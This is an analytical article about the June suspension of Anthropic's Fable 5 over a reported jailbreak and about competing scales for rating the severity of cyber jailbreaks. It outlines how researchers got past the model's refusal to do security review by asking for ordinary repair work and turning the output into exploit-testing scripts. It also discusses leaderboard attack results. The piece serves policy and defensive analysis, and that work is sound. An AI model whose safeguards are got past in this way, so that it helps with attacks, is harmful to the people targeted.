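On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it didn't describe. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had shut off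 both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but the talks had ended without a deal by the following Tuesday. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

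### Why Anthropic and the government disagreed

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, the Miami Herald reported. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Officials considered no other company's models as capable as Mythos, so they didn't regard those models as national security threats.

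Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access. Anthropic may have been right about the jailbreak but handled the officials badly.

Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of the company's models. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have been an occasion for controls that some officials already wanted.

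Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic later ran Amazon's task on weaker models, and some matched Fable 5, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, so the export controls on Anthropic did not keep this ability from foreign attackers.

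Anthropic also showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She described the paper in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped with ordinary repair work. The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the patches, in several steps and partly by hand. Moussouris argued that defenders do this work every day and that it did not bypass the safeguards.

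The company under attack had given Moussouris the paper, and she was campaigning against the controls. But her account of the experiment is specific, and Amazon could have corrected it. Her account also explains why weaker models did so well in Anthropic's tests, because known and planted vulnerabilities tend to be easier to find than ones that experts have missed for years.

Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison shows this only for the tasks in Amazon's report. The technique might have unlocked more of the model's ability on harder tasks. To find out, someone would have to use it to look for vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find. The government could reasonably have asked for that test, but there is no public sign that it ran one before it issued the order.

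### What the repair cost

When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier raises more false alarms, but didn't say how many more.

Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she wrote that this had happened. She had also thought that nobody could meaningfully fix it, but the classifier's block rate of over 99% for Amazon's technique counts against that view. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security writer described a false alarm in which the classifier moved him to Opus 4.8 while he was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

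If Anthropic's rating was correct, the repair did little for public safety, because attackers could already do the same things with other models. It mainly helped Anthropic get its product back on the market. Overrating a flaw's severity therefore harms people, who in this case included programmers trying to fix their own code.

Anthropic has since offered some defenders a way around the problem. In October it expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* to three tiers of access, each with looser safeguards than the last. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest tier but have to prove their identity, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but doesn't list Fable.

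### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July Anthropic published an early draft of a four-axis scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output considerably speeds up even experts |
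| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that turns a beginner into a competent hacker, but takes an expert prompter to operate, could score high on the first and low on the second.

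The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The person scoring can raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the vendor can't block the jailbreak soon or because it becomes much worse in combination with another.

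Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak in December 2021 that got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on that vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have kept the total down. But the scorer could then have raised the level, because the rules also allow this when a jailbreak reveals a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software.

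Today the capability gain would be zero, so the scoring would stop at once and the same jailbreak would get CJS-0.

If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would presumably also be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating on the scale, even though its discovery led to all users losing access to two models.

Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist, welcomed Anthropic's scale in *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026). He noted that many research papers count the forbidden prompts a jailbreak unlocks, which is a poor measure of its real impact. A jailbreak that unlocks 200 requests for information found in any textbook looks impressive by that count but would score zero on Anthropic's scale.

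### The channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic opened its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned. The channel pays nothing, though some coverage calls it a bug bounty. Researchers sign no NDA and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Anthropic promised to set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. That might prevent a repeat of June, when one of Anthropic's investors told officials about a jailbreak.

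Because the scale is published, a researcher can work out a likely score before sending a report. If she disagrees with the score Anthropic gives, she can name the axis she thinks it got wrong, although she has nobody to appeal to. Anthropic's paid biological bounty doesn't allow either, because its rubric is hidden. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many reports the channel has received or what scores it gave them, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic applies the scale consistently.

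### How a vendor could bend the score

Capability gain matters most, and it depends on which existing tools the vendor compares against and how thoroughly it tests them. Suppose a weaker model finds a vulnerability in only 5% of attempts. If the vendor runs it 50 times, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The vendor could then truthfully report that the weaker model can find the vulnerability too, although an attacker using it would fail on most attempts.

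Anthropic's draft offers a partial remedy by assigning a lower capability gain to jailbreaks with unreliable output, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the results that work. If the vendor also applied this discount to the tools it compares the jailbreak with, and published the number of attempts, it would have much more difficulty choosing a convenient baseline.

Delay also helps the vendor, because a report assessed late could get a lower score than it deserved on arrival. A jailbreak that beats every public tool in July may score zero in October because a competitor has released a better model. Recording the baseline on the day of the report would prevent this, and a second score could show how the danger had changed since.

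A jailbreak that a researcher keeps confidential may score zero for discoverability, while one posted on X gets the full score. This is reasonable as a measure of danger, because fewer people can use a secret jailbreak. But a careful reporter can end up with a less urgent rating than a reckless one, and publishing a jailbreak can push a vendor to respond faster.

The rule against lowering a level stops a manager from overruling the total, but the vendor still chooses the four numbers that make it up. A vendor that wants a low rating can get one by scoring the capability gain as zero.

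Labels such as "universal" can also hide disagreements. Anthropic stressed on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. According to CNAS, the model's documentation recorded that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but readers need to know how broad a jailbreak must be to qualify.

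FAR.AI's leaderboard sets its threshold for attacks at success on three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that none of the attacks tried on Fable 5 crossed that threshold, including 1,000 randomly assembled ones and 500 designed with expert guidance. This is good independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards are strong, but it can't show how serious Amazon's narrow jailbreak was.

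### The case for letting vendors grade reports

Only the vendor can compare a jailbreak's results with those of a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much ability the technique recovers, and search its records to see whether anyone else has used it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 partly for this kind of research. An outside judge would need the same access, and each additional person who receives a dangerous jailbreak might leak it.

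Vendors can also act quickly. If a jailbreak is helping an attacker disable a power grid, the company that can block it shouldn't have to wait for a committee to agree on a severity score. And a vendor that underrates a serious jailbreak may face lawsuits or another government order, so it has some reason to rate jailbreaks honestly.

Software companies often have the last word on severity too. When Anthropic reports a flaw in someone else's program and disagrees with the maintainer about its severity, it generally accepts the maintainer's view unless there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. But much less depends on that decision than on the rating of a jailbreak. Under Anthropic's new deadlines, reclassifying a software flaw as less serious delays publication by about 15 days. If a developer rates a jailbreak as trivial, it may never fix it, and the finder may earn nothing.

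These arguments support letting the vendor judge severity first, but they don't show that its judgement should be final. Anthropic named the weaker models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The comparison would be more convincing if someone independent had repeated it and published the result. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards, but it was Anthropic that reported their favourable opinion.

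### Governments and industry groups as judges

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models across the industry and judge how severe they are. It proposes rating them on four axes. "Universality" and "diffusion" roughly match "breadth" and "discoverability" in Anthropic's draft. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the output is and whether people could get it elsewhere. "Depth," which has no equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task.

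A government can compare models from competing companies and has no product to sell. But if the National Security Agency was already pressing for controls before anyone had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt the agency's neutrality. A fixed process would help mainly by making officials write down their evidence. In June, officials sent Anthropic a letter with no technical details, and the dispute took more than two weeks to resolve. A shared test might have settled it sooner.

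Mozilla's 0DIN already has a formula, described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, that a computer can use to score a jailbreak out of 10. The share of vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the range of subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to for 30%, and the quality of the output for 30%. The formula leaves out how much harm the answers could do, so a jailbreak that worked perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 even if all its answers were on Wikipedia. One that helped someone attack a hospital would score 3.65 if it gave perfect answers on a single subject, from one model out of ten and one vendor out of five.

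0DIN's score is harder to manipulate because it needs no judgement about existing tools, but for the same reason it doesn't measure danger very well. It would be useful for deciding which jailbreaks to test against other vendors' models. Anthropic's axes are more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw a model.

Resilient Cyber argues that companies shouldn't own the scale that rates their own products. It would prefer a broader body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. Its writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral either. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is also wary of Anthropic's ambitions, although it agrees with the company that Amazon's jailbreak was minor.

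Resilient Cyber also objects that a single number leaves out where the model is used. A jailbreak gets the same score whether the model is a customer-service chatbot or can change a company's servers. CVSS had this problem for years. Its scores didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the affected machines were exposed, and the US government eventually stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. Anthropic's scale could still help a developer decide what to fix first, but a business that runs the model would have to assess its own risk.

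In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry group, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest thing so far to an agreed scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though no one has confirmed that one was based on the other. The framework also covers cyberattacks, compares jailbreaks with existing tools and treats capability gain as the most important of four components.

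The Forum scores each component from zero to three. For capability gain, three means that the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. The Forum warns that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The Forum's draft has wider backing than Anthropic's, but the industry has no agreed scale in use yet.

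### Whether the scale would work for biology

Someone assessing a cyber jailbreak can run the code it produces and see within minutes whether it works. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen cannot be tested this way, because testing them would mean doing what the safeguards exist to prevent. Assessors have to rely on experts to judge whether the instructions are accurate and detailed enough to matter. Experts can disagree, and few outsiders could safely check their work.

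The changing baseline is a bigger problem. Log4Shell's drop to zero makes sense because the tools that help attackers find the vulnerability also help defenders find and patch it. Defenders have no comparable patch to protect people from a pathogen. If five models will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the instructions are no safer than when only one would, and more people can get them.

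Weak safeguards at one company could also excuse weak safeguards at another. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 249 of Gemini 3.1 Pro across subjects that included biological weapons. If either model would give the same answers as a jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic could rate a biological jailbreak of Fable 5 at zero. SpaceXAI and Google could each cite the other's model in the same way, so all three companies could defend their ratings and none would have to fix anything.

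A scale for biology could avoid this by comparing the output only with what people can find in libraries or through ordinary searches, not with what other jailbroken models provide. It could also drop the rule that ends the scoring at zero, so that a jailbreak with catastrophic potential gets a response even when it adds little to what is already available. Both changes would produce more high ratings and block more requests from legitimate biologists, but underrating a dangerous jailbreak could lead to many deaths.
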